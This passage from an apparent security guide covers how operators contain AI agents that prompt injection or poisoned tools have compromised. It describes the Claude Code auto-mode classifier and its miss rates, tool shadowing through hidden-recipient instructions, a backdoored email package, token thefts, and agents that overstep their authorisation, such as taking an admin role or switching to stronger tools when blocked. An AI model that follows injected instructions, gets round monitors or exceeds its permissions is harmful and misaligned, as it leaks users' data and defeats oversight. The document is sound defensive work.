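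Removal also works better on instructions than on false facts. In the Amazon tests, Zhang and colleagues used a filter that completely removed 78 to 85% of attacks that gave the agent a new objective. It completely removed only 26 to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure, because these read like ordinary business information. AgentSentry showed the same weakness when its developers tailored attacks to it. Of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent, two also got past AgentSentry, and both stated a false recipient as a plain fact. An operator can therefore clean a result and continue when the suspicious text is clearly an order to the agent. If the result may contain false data, the operator has to check it against another source or withhold all of it.

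### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the best-documented check in wide use. It originally asked the user before running commands or changing files, but users approved nearly every request. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether each action should go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on March 24, and it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

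Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those inside the project, where version control lets the user review changes. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. When auto mode starts, it suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. The classifier also checks tasks when the agent hands them to a sub-agent, because inside the sub-agent those instructions would look like a user's request.

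The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because injected text enters through them. If a file tells the agent to send a project's secret keys to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the call because the user didn't ask to send the keys anywhere. However, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

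It first runs a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured the error rates on real calls by its employees, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
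|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of only 52 actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

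Later tests produced very different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 11%. After improvements, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research wrote to defeat it. In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

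besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much worse result. The test used 128 scenarios about routine jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting services, with instructions of varying precision. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. That figure deserves caution because it is second-hand and a language model did most of the labelling, with some human verification. But it fits Anthropic's own account, because vague instructions make consent hardest to judge. By the summary's figures, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, which shows how much depends on which actions a check covers.

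When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and the reason as the result of its tool call. It also receives an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer way to do the task, and not to work around the block. The session continues, but after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

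False positives are less disruptive when the agent can continue after a refused call. If 0.4% of harmless calls are wrongly refused and the errors are independent, a session of 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false refusal. Ending the session at the first refusal would interrupt more than half of such sessions, whereas refusing only the call usually means one retry.

### What a single block leaves behind

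A single block works best when one call would do all the damage. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Nothing in the environment was hostile, and Claude could still continue with a narrower role or ask the user.

When an agent is under attack, blocking a single action leaves the injected text in its context, along with any reasoning the agent wrote after reading it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that reasoning. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, the paper's system estimates how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and then without each tool result. If a tool result has more influence than the request, the system cleans the result, replaces the agent's later reasoning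 with a placeholder, and asks the agent to decide again. Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with this method, and 1.75% of the time when the result was cleaned but the reasoning was kept. Both rates are low, but the sixfold difference suggests that an agent's own earlier reasoning can lead it back to the attacker's goal.

Harmless-looking steps can also add up to a harmful result. In one group of AgentSentry tests, the agent was supposed to send information to an approved recipient, but the attack led it to read additional material first and include that in the message. Each read was an ordinary action, and the final call used the right tool and the right address. With AgentSentry's full method, 7 of 48 such attacks succeeded, compared with 43 of 48 when Zhang and colleagues switched off the part that tracks changes across several steps. Switching it off made almost no difference to attacks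 that simply changed the recipient, because the final call already showed the change.

Finally, an agent that is still pursuing an attacker's aim may achieve it through a different action that the check allows.

### Counting refusals

Defenders of narrow blocks can reply that blocked actions also provide evidence. One block may be a mistake, but several in a short time suggest that something is steering the agent, and the operator can then take broader measures. Auto mode's limits work this way, and Aegis can automatically revoke an agent's access after repeated violations.

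One refusal is often too little evidence to justify halting the agent. For a rough calculation, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, a classifier with auto mode's published error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be correct. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, so halting at the first would be disruptive. Three false refusals in a row should be much rarer, though not as rare as if the errors were independent, because one misunderstanding can cause all three.

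Counting refusals has two weaknesses. It misses a series of steps that each look harmless, because the check refuses none of them. It also gives a compromised agent several attempts. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower when the agent repeats nearly the same action, since the classifier is likely to catch it again, but it could be close to 43% when the attempts differ.

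The limit should therefore depend on how much harm one success would do. Three attempts may be reasonable for an agent that keeps trying to delete temporary files the user can restore, but that is too many for sending confidential data outside the company, which nobody can undo. Anthropic has since put data theft in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, although the classifier still has to recognise the theft. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) draws on a year of running a browser agent to argue for limits in ordinary code instead. Detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, and Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to banking and email. Ordinary code can enforce a ban on a whole class of action more reliably than a classifier can judge each case, but the ban also blocks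 legitimate uses.

### The office assistant's email

The employee asked only what was on tomorrow's calendar. A classifier that receives this question and the assistant's tool calls has good reason to refuse an email of invoices to a stranger, even without reading the invitation. A rule like *SPILLWAY*'s would also refuse it, because the address comes from the free text of a calendar entry. If someone is available to review the email, holding it is better than refusing it, because the request may be genuine and a phone call could settle that.

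The block keeps the invoices inside the company for now, but both they and the instruction are still in the assistant's context. After saving a copy of the context, the operator can remove the instruction, the invoices and whatever the assistant wrote after reading the entry. The meeting's time and place can stay, so the employee still gets an answer. The calendar entry and the assistant's long-term memory need cleaning too. If the assistant tries again to send the invoices to an outsider, the operator should take a broader measure right away.

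A subtler invitation could defeat this check. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to pay a supplier, and the calendar entry gave a false total for the invoice. The payment tool and the supplier's account would both be correct. To catch the error, the check would have to accept the amount only from the invoice in the payment service.

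## When should a tool be disabled or restricted?

Blocking a single call works when the operator can recognise the dangerous call. If the agent may try again in a different form, or nobody yet knows which of its calls are harmful, the operator can disable or restrict the whole tool. Disabling "send email", for example, stops every later email, whatever its recipient or wording.

### Where to remove a tool

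The operator can remove a tool from the list the model reads. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies a tool by its bare name removes it from the model's context, and the agent can't use it starting with its next tool call. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that begin with "rm", leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls.

A gateway can instead refuse the call when it arrives. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes the company's hosted service for agents, where the server denies any call to a tool that the session hasn't enabled.

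The operator can also restrict the agent's account at the outside service, for example by withdrawing its permission to send mail. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that the service's permissions and ChatGPT's own action settings are independent checks. An administrator who turns off an action in ChatGPT may therefore leave behind an access token that could still be used to perform it.

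Disabling a tool may not affect an agent that is already running. On Anthropic's hosted service, edits to an agent's tools apply only to sessions that start later. To change a running session, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, the operator interrupts it, waits for it to become idle, and sends a complete new tool list. The update fails if the session has a workflow run open, even after an interrupt. The operator then has to wait for the run to end or send a message asking the agent to stop it. Asking a possibly compromised agent to stop its own work is poor containment, so if a run is open, the operator should withdraw the agent's permission at the outside service.

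Disabling a tool may also lead the agent to use a more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They often did, and more often after the weaker tool temporarily failed. The researchers didn't test deliberate blocks, but an agent whose "send email" calls keep returning errors might well try to send the message from a command line. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after failures, so the operator should check which stronger tools remain before disabling a weak one.

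### Restricting a tool instead

| Measure | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the tool | Use its other tools | All legitimate use of the tool stops |
| Make it read-only | Search and read | The agent still takes in hostile text and can still collect data |
| Limit its destinations | Send to approved people or sites | Other tools may reach the forbidden ones |
| Require approval for each use | Everything, after a wait | The reviewer has to be available and attentive |

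Many products offer a read-only setting. In Anthropic's connectors (its term for integrations), administrators can allow, block, or require approval for each write or delete tool. Anthropic notes that blocking these tools keeps the connector read-only. ChatGPT has separate switches for read and write actions in many apps. A read-only setting helps against attacks that change or delete records. It does less against theft, because the agent can still read the data, and some read tools can also send it out. For example, a web request can include stolen text in the URL.

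*AGATE* (2026), a paper on a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, found a possible sign that agents switch to read channels when execution is restricted. After the researchers narrowed what agents could execute, the number of cases that reached an effect through a read channel rose from 3 to 8. The two counts cover different sets of effects, so they don't measure how often agents switched.

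Labeling a tool read-only gives much weaker protection than restricting it to read-only permissions. MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains that these labels are only hints. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

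Limiting where a tool can send data preserves most of its value when people mainly use it inside the company. The limit works best when it checks a clearly defined field, such as an email's recipient. Rules that match free text are easy to evade, even by accident. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code. The rule doesn't match the same upload written as "git -C . push".

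Requiring approval is least disruptive when the tool is rarely used and someone is available to answer. Anthropic's hosted sessions wait indefinitely for a decision, so an unattended overnight job may make no progress until morning. If the tool is used often, reviewers may start approving everything; Claude Code's users approved nearly everything.

The choice depends mainly on whether the operator suspects the tool or the agent. A tool that may itself be compromised should be disabled, because a read-only setting in the agent's software doesn't control what the tool's own code does. If the tool is sound but something may be misleading the agent, restricting the tool usually stops the harm with less disruption.

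### When the misbehaving tool is the wrong one to disable

Tool poisoning makes it hard to tell which tool is at fault. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent with a legitimate, carefully reviewed tool for sending email. An attacker publishes a second tool, "calculate_metrics", on an unrelated server. Its description contains an instruction to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient whenever the agent emails a report. The agent reads all its tool descriptions together, so it follows this instruction the next time it uses the email tool to send a report. CrowdStrike calls this variant tool shadowing.

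An alert would point to the email tool, because the strange recipient appears there. Disabling that tool stops this leak but also stops all legitimate email, and the poisoned description of "calculate_metrics" can still influence calls to other tools. Refusing calls to "calculate_metrics" at the gateway doesn't help, because the attack works even if the agent never calls it. The operator has to remove "calculate_metrics" from the tool list so that the model no longer reads its description. A session that has already loaded the description may also need a fresh context.

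While looking for the source, the operator can limit the email tool to known recipients. Searching every tool description for the attacker's address may be enough to find the source. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, also lists specialised software, including MCP-Scan, which checks descriptions and settings for hidden instructions before the agent runs, and MindGuard, which analyses the model's decision and traces a manipulated call to the poisoned tool, even if that tool never ran. Once the operator has removed the calculation tool, they can lift the limit on email.

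### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also be safe when the operator approves it and become malicious later. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that this had happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark confirmed the backdoor and said it had no connection to the package, which it called an impersonation. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious behaviour to that version.

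The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 leaked emails a day is a guess based on assumptions about how many organisations used the package and how much email they sent. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, the public library that distributed it. That didn't remove copies already installed, so each operator still had to disable their own.

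Here disabling the email tool was right, although the symptom was the same as in CrowdStrike's example. An operator can tell the two cases apart by comparing the agent's tool call with the email that was sent. If the extra recipient is in the call's arguments, something in the agent's context put it there. If it appears only in the sent email, the tool or the mail service added it. This comparison requires logs from both the agent's software and the mail service.

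*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a trusted tool can change:

- The server replaces a harmless description with a poisoned one.
- It redirects requests to a machine the attacker controls.
- An update adds a backdoor to the code and leaves the tool's interface as it was.
- Other software that the tool depends on becomes malicious.
- Many small changes gradually turn the tool into a harmful one.

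A signature check on descriptions, like the one in *SafeHarness*, catches the first but may miss the others. Pinning the version of an installed package, so that it can't update without approval, is stronger and would have kept postmark-mcp's users on version 1.0.15. But pinning also delays legitimate security fixes, and it doesn't work for a server that someone else hosts, because its owner can change the code at any time. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification includes a notification for changes to the list of tools, but the server sends it, so a malicious server can withhold it.

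After an administrator approves a connection to an outside server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. An administrator who refreshes the list sees what has changed, and new actions are off by default. Calls may fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when this happens, so a harmless update can disable a tool until someone reports the problem. The snapshot also doesn't cover the tool's code.

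Operators can also enable only the tools an agent needs. Microsoft advises them to turn off the "Allow all" setting for MCP connections and select tools individually. This reduces what a hijacked agent can do and keeps disabled tools' descriptions from misleading the model. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) formally defines the aim as choosing the policy that exposes the fewest effects while keeping usefulness for the request above a set threshold. Its system only approximates this, using fixed request categories and labels for each tool. An operator can do something similar by checking which tools an agent used in the past month and disabling the rest, though this may remove tools needed only at the end of a quarter.

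### Restricting tools after an agent reads untrusted text

The restrictions so far stay in place until someone changes them. Capability attenuation instead reduces an agent's permissions automatically when it reads something untrusted. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose it as part of a defence against instructions that spread from one agent to another. The rule works as follows:

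1. The agent reads content from outside, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message.
2. The software that runs the agent marks its state as contaminated. It does this for any untrusted content, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious.
3. The agent may continue to summarise, classify, extract and analyse. It may also write ordinary files, which the software marks as tainted.
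4. The software denies high-risk actions or holds them for approval. These include sending messages or email, running commands, using the network, changing permissions, and writing to trusted memory or to files that load automatically.
5. Full permissions return only after the context is reset or something outside the model clears the content. That could be a person's approval, a signature check, or ordinary code that extracts a few fixed fields.

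A policy engine outside the model enforces the restriction, so the model can't lift it, and it still works when the model fails to recognise an injected instruction. Zha and Wang prove that their full defence prevents tainted content from driving a high-risk action after being stored and read again. The proof assumes that the software checks every high-risk action and every relevant read, and that labels on tainted files persist between sessions.

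They also tested switching tools off. Disabling messaging stopped malicious instructions from spreading, and disabling file writing stopped them from persisting in an agent's files, but neither measure prevented both. Disabling both tools did, but it also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

In tests on one agent framework, Zha and Wang's full defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. This is encouraging but limited evidence for attenuation, because three other protections were also active. The evidence on usability is weaker still. They report that agents still handled requests, updated memory and sent authorised messages, but give no completion rate or count of false denials and postpone measuring delay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such controls by false denials, delay and the burden on users as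 well as by the attacks they stop.

*AGATE* gives some idea of how often restrictions might block harmless actions, although it uses a different method that looks for recently read content in later calls. It denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios, though a denial doesn't necessarily mean the task failed. Four everyday tasks tested separately produced no false positives. The researchers removed four false denials by checking only the parts of a command-line call that could transmit data, instead of also checking the agent's explanation of what it was doing.

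Strict attenuation could be very disruptive for an office assistant. Nearly every useful task begins with an email or calendar entry that someone else wrote, so the assistant would be contaminated within minutes and need approval for every reply. Operators can reduce the disruption by starting a new context for each task, or by having ordinary code extract only the time and place of a meeting so that the assistant never reads the description. It seems sensible to apply strict attenuation in full to unattended agents that read material from strangers, and to use it elsewhere as a temporary measure after an alert.

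### Matching the measure to the incident

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends different measures for different types of incident.

| Type of incident | Immediate containment |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | Disable the affected connector or data source; limit the AI feature to a smaller group |
| Prompt injection | Block or remove the malicious content and prevent the agent from retrieving it again; add stricter filters or human approval |
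| Agent or tool abuse | Disable tools or make them read-only; require approval for high-impact actions; replace credentials |
| Unsafe handling of output | Disable features that display or run the output until the operator has made it safe |
| Supply chain compromise | Disable the suspicious plugin, tool or integration immediately; replace the keys it could have used |

This practical advice rightly doesn't treat every incident as a reason to disable tools. For prompt injection, it starts with the content. But to follow it, the operator has to identify the type of incident first. CrowdStrike's calculation tool is a supply chain compromise, but it looks like abuse of the email tool, and an operator who classifies it that way will restrict the wrong tool. The centre allows for more than one classification. When two are plausible, the operator can take the less disruptive measure from each,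 such as requiring approval for email while disabling the newest outside tool.

### What if another tool can do the same thing?

A serious objection to disabling tools, as to incomplete checks on calls, is that another route to the same effect may remain. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed the tools of one coding agent during one session. Removing every tool named for a particular effect still left 5 of 10 effects reachable through a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands. That is a small sample, but Anthropic's documentation describes the same problem. A rule that denies access to a file covers Claude Code's file tools and the common commands it recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Similarly, blocking the web tool doesn't cut off web access if the agent can still run a download command.

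Defenders of restrictions reply that the policy should name the effect or the data to protect, instead of the tool. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express this as a rule that denies an action if all three of these conditions hold:

- it sends something to an external recipient
- untrusted input has influenced it
- it carries sensitive information

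The Forge system records which events each action depends on and passes along their trust and sensitivity labels. If an agent reads a supplier's document and then a confidential file, Forge treats any later email that depends on both as untrusted and sensitive, and blocks it from leaving the company. The agent can still send an email that depends only on a public document. This is narrower than capability attenuation, which would restrict both emails if the public document came from outside. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Forge was about as secure as a stricter method of tracking information, and agents using Forge completed substantially more tasks.

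*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* applies a related rule at the gateway. It assigns each tool to one or more classes of effect, and a call can proceed only if the user's request permits all of that tool's classes and forbids none. An agent couldn't get around a ban on external messages by using a second email tool, provided that tool had been classified correctly.

The reply is mostly convincing, but it doesn't show that powerful tools are safe. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and that the labels are accurate. A shell can do almost anything, so the policy has to either treat most commands as possible external messages or rely on a sandbox that blocks the network. An operator with neither such a strict policy nor a sandbox probably needs to disable the shell.

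### Restricting the office assistant

The operator of the office assistant could temporarily require approval before anything based on payment records leaves the company. This rule would cover email, calendar invitations to outside guests, and changes to any code repository that outsiders can read. It addresses the concern that the assistant might send the invoices through the calendar once email is blocked.

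If the assistant's software can't enforce such a rule, the operator can approximate it with ordinary settings that require approval for email and calendar changes but let searching and drafting continue. The operator should disable payments and changes to the repository until the investigation ends, because a payment may be impossible to recover.

The operator can then look for where the stranger's address came from. It was in the assistant's request to send the email, so the email tool's code didn't add it. If the address appears only in the calendar entry, no tool needs replacing, and the restrictions can end once the operator removes the entry and cleans the assistant's context and memory. If it also appears in a tool's description, the operator should remove that tool before restoring the others.

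## When should a whole integration be cut off?

An integration can give an agent a dozen tools through a single credential. Disabling those tools in the agent's software doesn't stop a thief who has copied the credential from using it. Disabling tools one at a time also does little if an attacker controls the service behind all of them. In both cases, the operator has to end the connection itself.

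### What connects an agent to a service

Many services let outside software connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. The connection has four main parts:

- An app registration is the service's record of a program that may connect. It usually includes an identifier and a secret key.
- A delegated permission is consent from a user or administrator for the program to do certain things on their behalf, such as reading a calendar.
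- An access token is a string of characters that the program attaches to each request to prove it has that permission. It often expires within hours.
- A refresh token lasts longer. The program exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires, so the user doesn't have to log in again.

Some agents instead use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and often comes with a fixed API key. Anyone with a copy of a token or key can usually use it.

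An expiry date doesn't always limit how long a stolen token works. Okta, whose software manages logins and permissions for other organisations, issues tokens for its administration interface that last 30 days. According to Okta's *API token management*, each use renews them, so a thief can keep a stolen one working indefinitely. They stop working if someone deactivates the account that created them. To avoid interruptions, Okta recommends creating them from a service account that will stay active and has the highest level of permissions. Deactivating that account in an emergency would then break every program that relies on one of its tokens.

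### A full cut-off, in order

The operator should first save the logs and find out what depends on the connection. The console described in Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, for example, helps by showing how many active connections an administrator is about to end. The cut-off itself has six steps.

| Step | What survives if the operator misses it |
|---|---|
| 1. Disable the app registration, or the agent's right to connect | Anyone with a refresh token or key can keep getting new access tokens |
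| 2. Revoke refresh tokens | They may work again once the operator restores the connection |
| 3. Revoke access tokens, or make the service refuse them | Copies work until they expire |
| 4. Replace secret keys, API keys and service account passwords | A thief can connect without any of the revoked tokens |
| 5. Find other connections to the same service, such as ones that employees set up themselves | The agent or the attacker still has a way in |
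| 6. Check the service's logs, and replace any passwords or keys stored in data the attacker could read | The attacker can move on to other systems |

The order matters because if an operator revokes only the access tokens, a thief can exchange a refresh token for a new access token seconds later.

Okta's controls for agents show how easily a cut-off can be incomplete. In a support article, as it stood in June 2026, Okta tells administrators to disable three components by hand: the agent's record, the linked application through which people sign in to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire or an administrator revokes them. No event triggers this procedure automatically, including a policy violation. Okta advises anyone who needs a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and write a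 manual procedure. On its product page, however, Okta promises "an instant kill switch" with containment across every system.

The product has since moved closer to that promise. On December 2, 2026, Okta (2026) released a "Runtime Kill Switch" to its preview environments. It works through the Agent Gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the services they use. When an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds. According to Okta's current help page, this also blocks unexpired access tokens. An administrator still has to deactivate the agent, and the gateway can't block requests that bypass it, such as those made with a stolen key that the service accepts directly.

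Deactivation also leaves the agent's credentials unchanged, so a stolen key could work again when an administrator reactivates the agent. Administrators can deactivate a key separately, but if the agent has only one, they need to add a replacement first.

This procedure cuts the agent off from everything Okta controls. To cut off a single integration, an administrator can deactivate the agent's connection to that service and leave the others working. Okta's *Connect AI agents to resources* describes a milder option, which is to allow or deny particular permissions within a connection.

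Okta isn't the only company whose tokens can keep working after an agent is shut off. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another agent platform, says that even an agent that an administrator has permanently revoked keeps valid tokens until they expire. Some connections may also be entirely outside the identity provider's control. Scalekit's *When an Employee Leaves, Who Revokes Their AI Agent's Access?* (2026), a vendor's post, warns that disabling a departing employee's Okta account may not end connections the employee made through AI tools.

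### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chatbot for companies' websites. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services.

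From August 8 to 18, the attacker used those tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems, including support cases and records of accounts and sales opportunities. The attacker was mainly looking for more credentials in the data, such as cloud access keys and passwords. SOCRadar's *Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were affected, including the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

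The early response was fairly narrow. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on August 20, according to BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* (2025). Salesloft asked administrators to log in again and reconnect, and said that customers who didn't use the Salesforce integration were unaffected.

That turned out to be wrong. On August 28, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace (Lowenstein Sandler, *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*).

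Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reports that Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, at 04:09 UTC. By that evening, it had disabled every Salesloft integration, including those of Salesloft's main sales platform. Salesloft took Drift itself offline on September 5, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites.

Salesforce restored the connection to the main platform on September 7, after ten days, but customers had to reconcile their records before syncing could resume. Drift returned on September 16, after eleven days offline, but some of its integrations were still missing. Salesforce kept its own connection to Drift disabled "until further notice".

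Customers of the main platform could still make calls, book meetings and send planned sequences of emails. They couldn't synchronise records with Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's AI agents kept running on the last data they had received. This preserved a lot of useful work, but an agent working from old data can give a confident summary of a deal that fell through the day before.

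The narrower measure of replacing the tokens and reconnecting wasn't enough to restore trust in Drift, because customers were giving new tokens to a system that the attacker might still be able to reach. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, which means it ended more than two weeks after the first tokens were revoked. Salesloft reported no second theft from Salesforce, but nobody could have counted on that in August.

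Customers could also have accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's known network addresses. This would have blocked requests that used stolen tokens from elsewhere, but not requests an attacker sent from inside Drift's own environment.

In hindsight, Salesforce did not need to cut off the main sales platform. Mandiant confirmed that the platform was technically separate from Drift and found only limited reconnaissance there. But the attacker had come in through Salesloft's GitHub account, so Salesforce had good reason on August 28 to suspect both products. It lifted the restriction on the platform once Mandiant had checked the separation.

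### The Gainsight incident

Gainsight makes software that companies use to manage relationships with existing customers. Krempges (2025), a Gainsight employee, collected the company's notices about the incident in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*. The earliest notices are in an archive of the same name.

On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about API calls that used the Gainsight app's connection but came from network addresses outside the approved list. That evening, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Advisory* (2025), Salesforce issued a public warning. It revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Gainsight's apps and temporarily removed the apps from its marketplace.

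Salesforce first named three affected customers, then sent Gainsight a longer list on November 21. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to Particle News' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after suspected OAuth abuse*. It is less clear what the attackers took. On November 20, Gainsight said that Salesforce had not yet provided details of any stolen data. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have data from many organisations. Mandiant later found no evidence of an active attacker in the logs of Gainsight's main product, so the source of the misused tokens remained uncertain.

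HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong, whose services exchange data with Gainsight, also disabled their connections to it. Google disabled Gainsight's OAuth registrations, which locked out people who logged in to Gainsight with a Google account. Some automated rules that didn't use Salesforce also failed until Gainsight released a fix the next day.

| Gainsight's connection to | Disabled | Available again |
|---|---|---|
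| Salesforce (main product) | November 19 | December 10–11, after about three weeks |
| HubSpot | By November 21 | December 18, after about four weeks |
| Gong | By November 22 | December 19, after about four weeks |
| Zendesk | By November 21 | December 24, after nearly five weeks |

Customers also had to reauthorise their connections. Before the Salesforce link returned, Gainsight switched off the automatic import of participants into customers' campaigns to keep outdated records out. Salesforce connections then began to drop 30 days after reauthorisation, and the companies didn't fix this until late January.

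Salesforce could have revoked only the tokens of the three customers it had identified, since Gainsight said that each misused token gave access to only one customer's data. But the list of identified customers grew two days later, and those added would have remained exposed. Enforcing the list of approved addresses would have blocked the suspicious calls while letting normal ones through. Gainsight recommended this, and it seems a good permanent safeguard, but Salesforce couldn't rely on it alone while the source of the tokens was unknown.

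As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Gainsight's other products along with the main one. CrowdStrike later found no attacker activity in five of them and confirmed that they were separate from the main product. Gainsight could probably have restored them sooner if it had been able to show this separation on the first day.

In both cases, restoring the connections took much longer than cutting them, because each connected company wanted evidence that the supplier was safe. So an operator who cuts off a supplier should plan for weeks without it, even if the alert might turn out to be minor.

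### How far these cases apply to agents

Drift was a chatbot, but the attacker copied its access tokens and used them directly, without tricking a language model. They could have done the same to other kinds of software integration, such as an ordinary calendar plugin.

The cases are good evidence of what happens when an agent's credential or supplier is compromised, because many agents connect to services with the same kinds of tokens. Halting every agent that used Drift wouldn't have stopped the thief. The services had to refuse the tokens. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke the keys in each outside service.

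The cases are much less informative about prompt injection. The misuse of Gainsight's connection was visible because the calls came from unapproved addresses. An agent that follows an injected instruction uses its own valid token from its usual address, so checking addresses would not reveal the misuse. Cutting off one integration also leaves the instruction in the agent's context, and the agent may look for another way to carry it out.

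### Why shared credentials force a broad cut

Suppose ten agents share an API key for a mail service. If someone steals the key, the service can't tell the thief from the agents, or one agent from another. Revoking the key stops all ten agents until the operator gives each of them a new one, so the operator may hesitate to revoke it.

Separate credentials make a narrower cut possible, and short lifetimes limit the harm from a copy that nobody has noticed.

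| Credentials | What revoking one interrupts | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed key for ten agents | All ten agents | Until someone revokes it |
| A fixed key for each agent | One agent | Until someone revokes it |
| A short-lived token for each agent and task | One task | Until it expires, or sooner if the service refuses it |

Gateways can issue credentials in this way. In July 2026, Okta (2026) explained that IT teams often give agents from outside suppliers fixed credentials because they can't easily change the agents' code. This results in broad access and no record of which user was behind a request. With its Agent Gateway, an agent's request goes through these steps:

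1. The agent asks the gateway to call a tool.
2. The gateway checks the agent's identity and the user on whose behalf it is acting.
3. It checks the policies that apply to the agent.
4. It obtains a short-lived credential for the outside service and makes the connection, without giving the credential to the agent.

An administrator can then stop one agent at the gateway without replacing credentials or interrupting other agents. Because the agent never has the service's credential, a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (Anthony, 2026) describes a similar approach by the password company 1Password, whose system grants permissions when a task needs them and keeps credentials outside the model.

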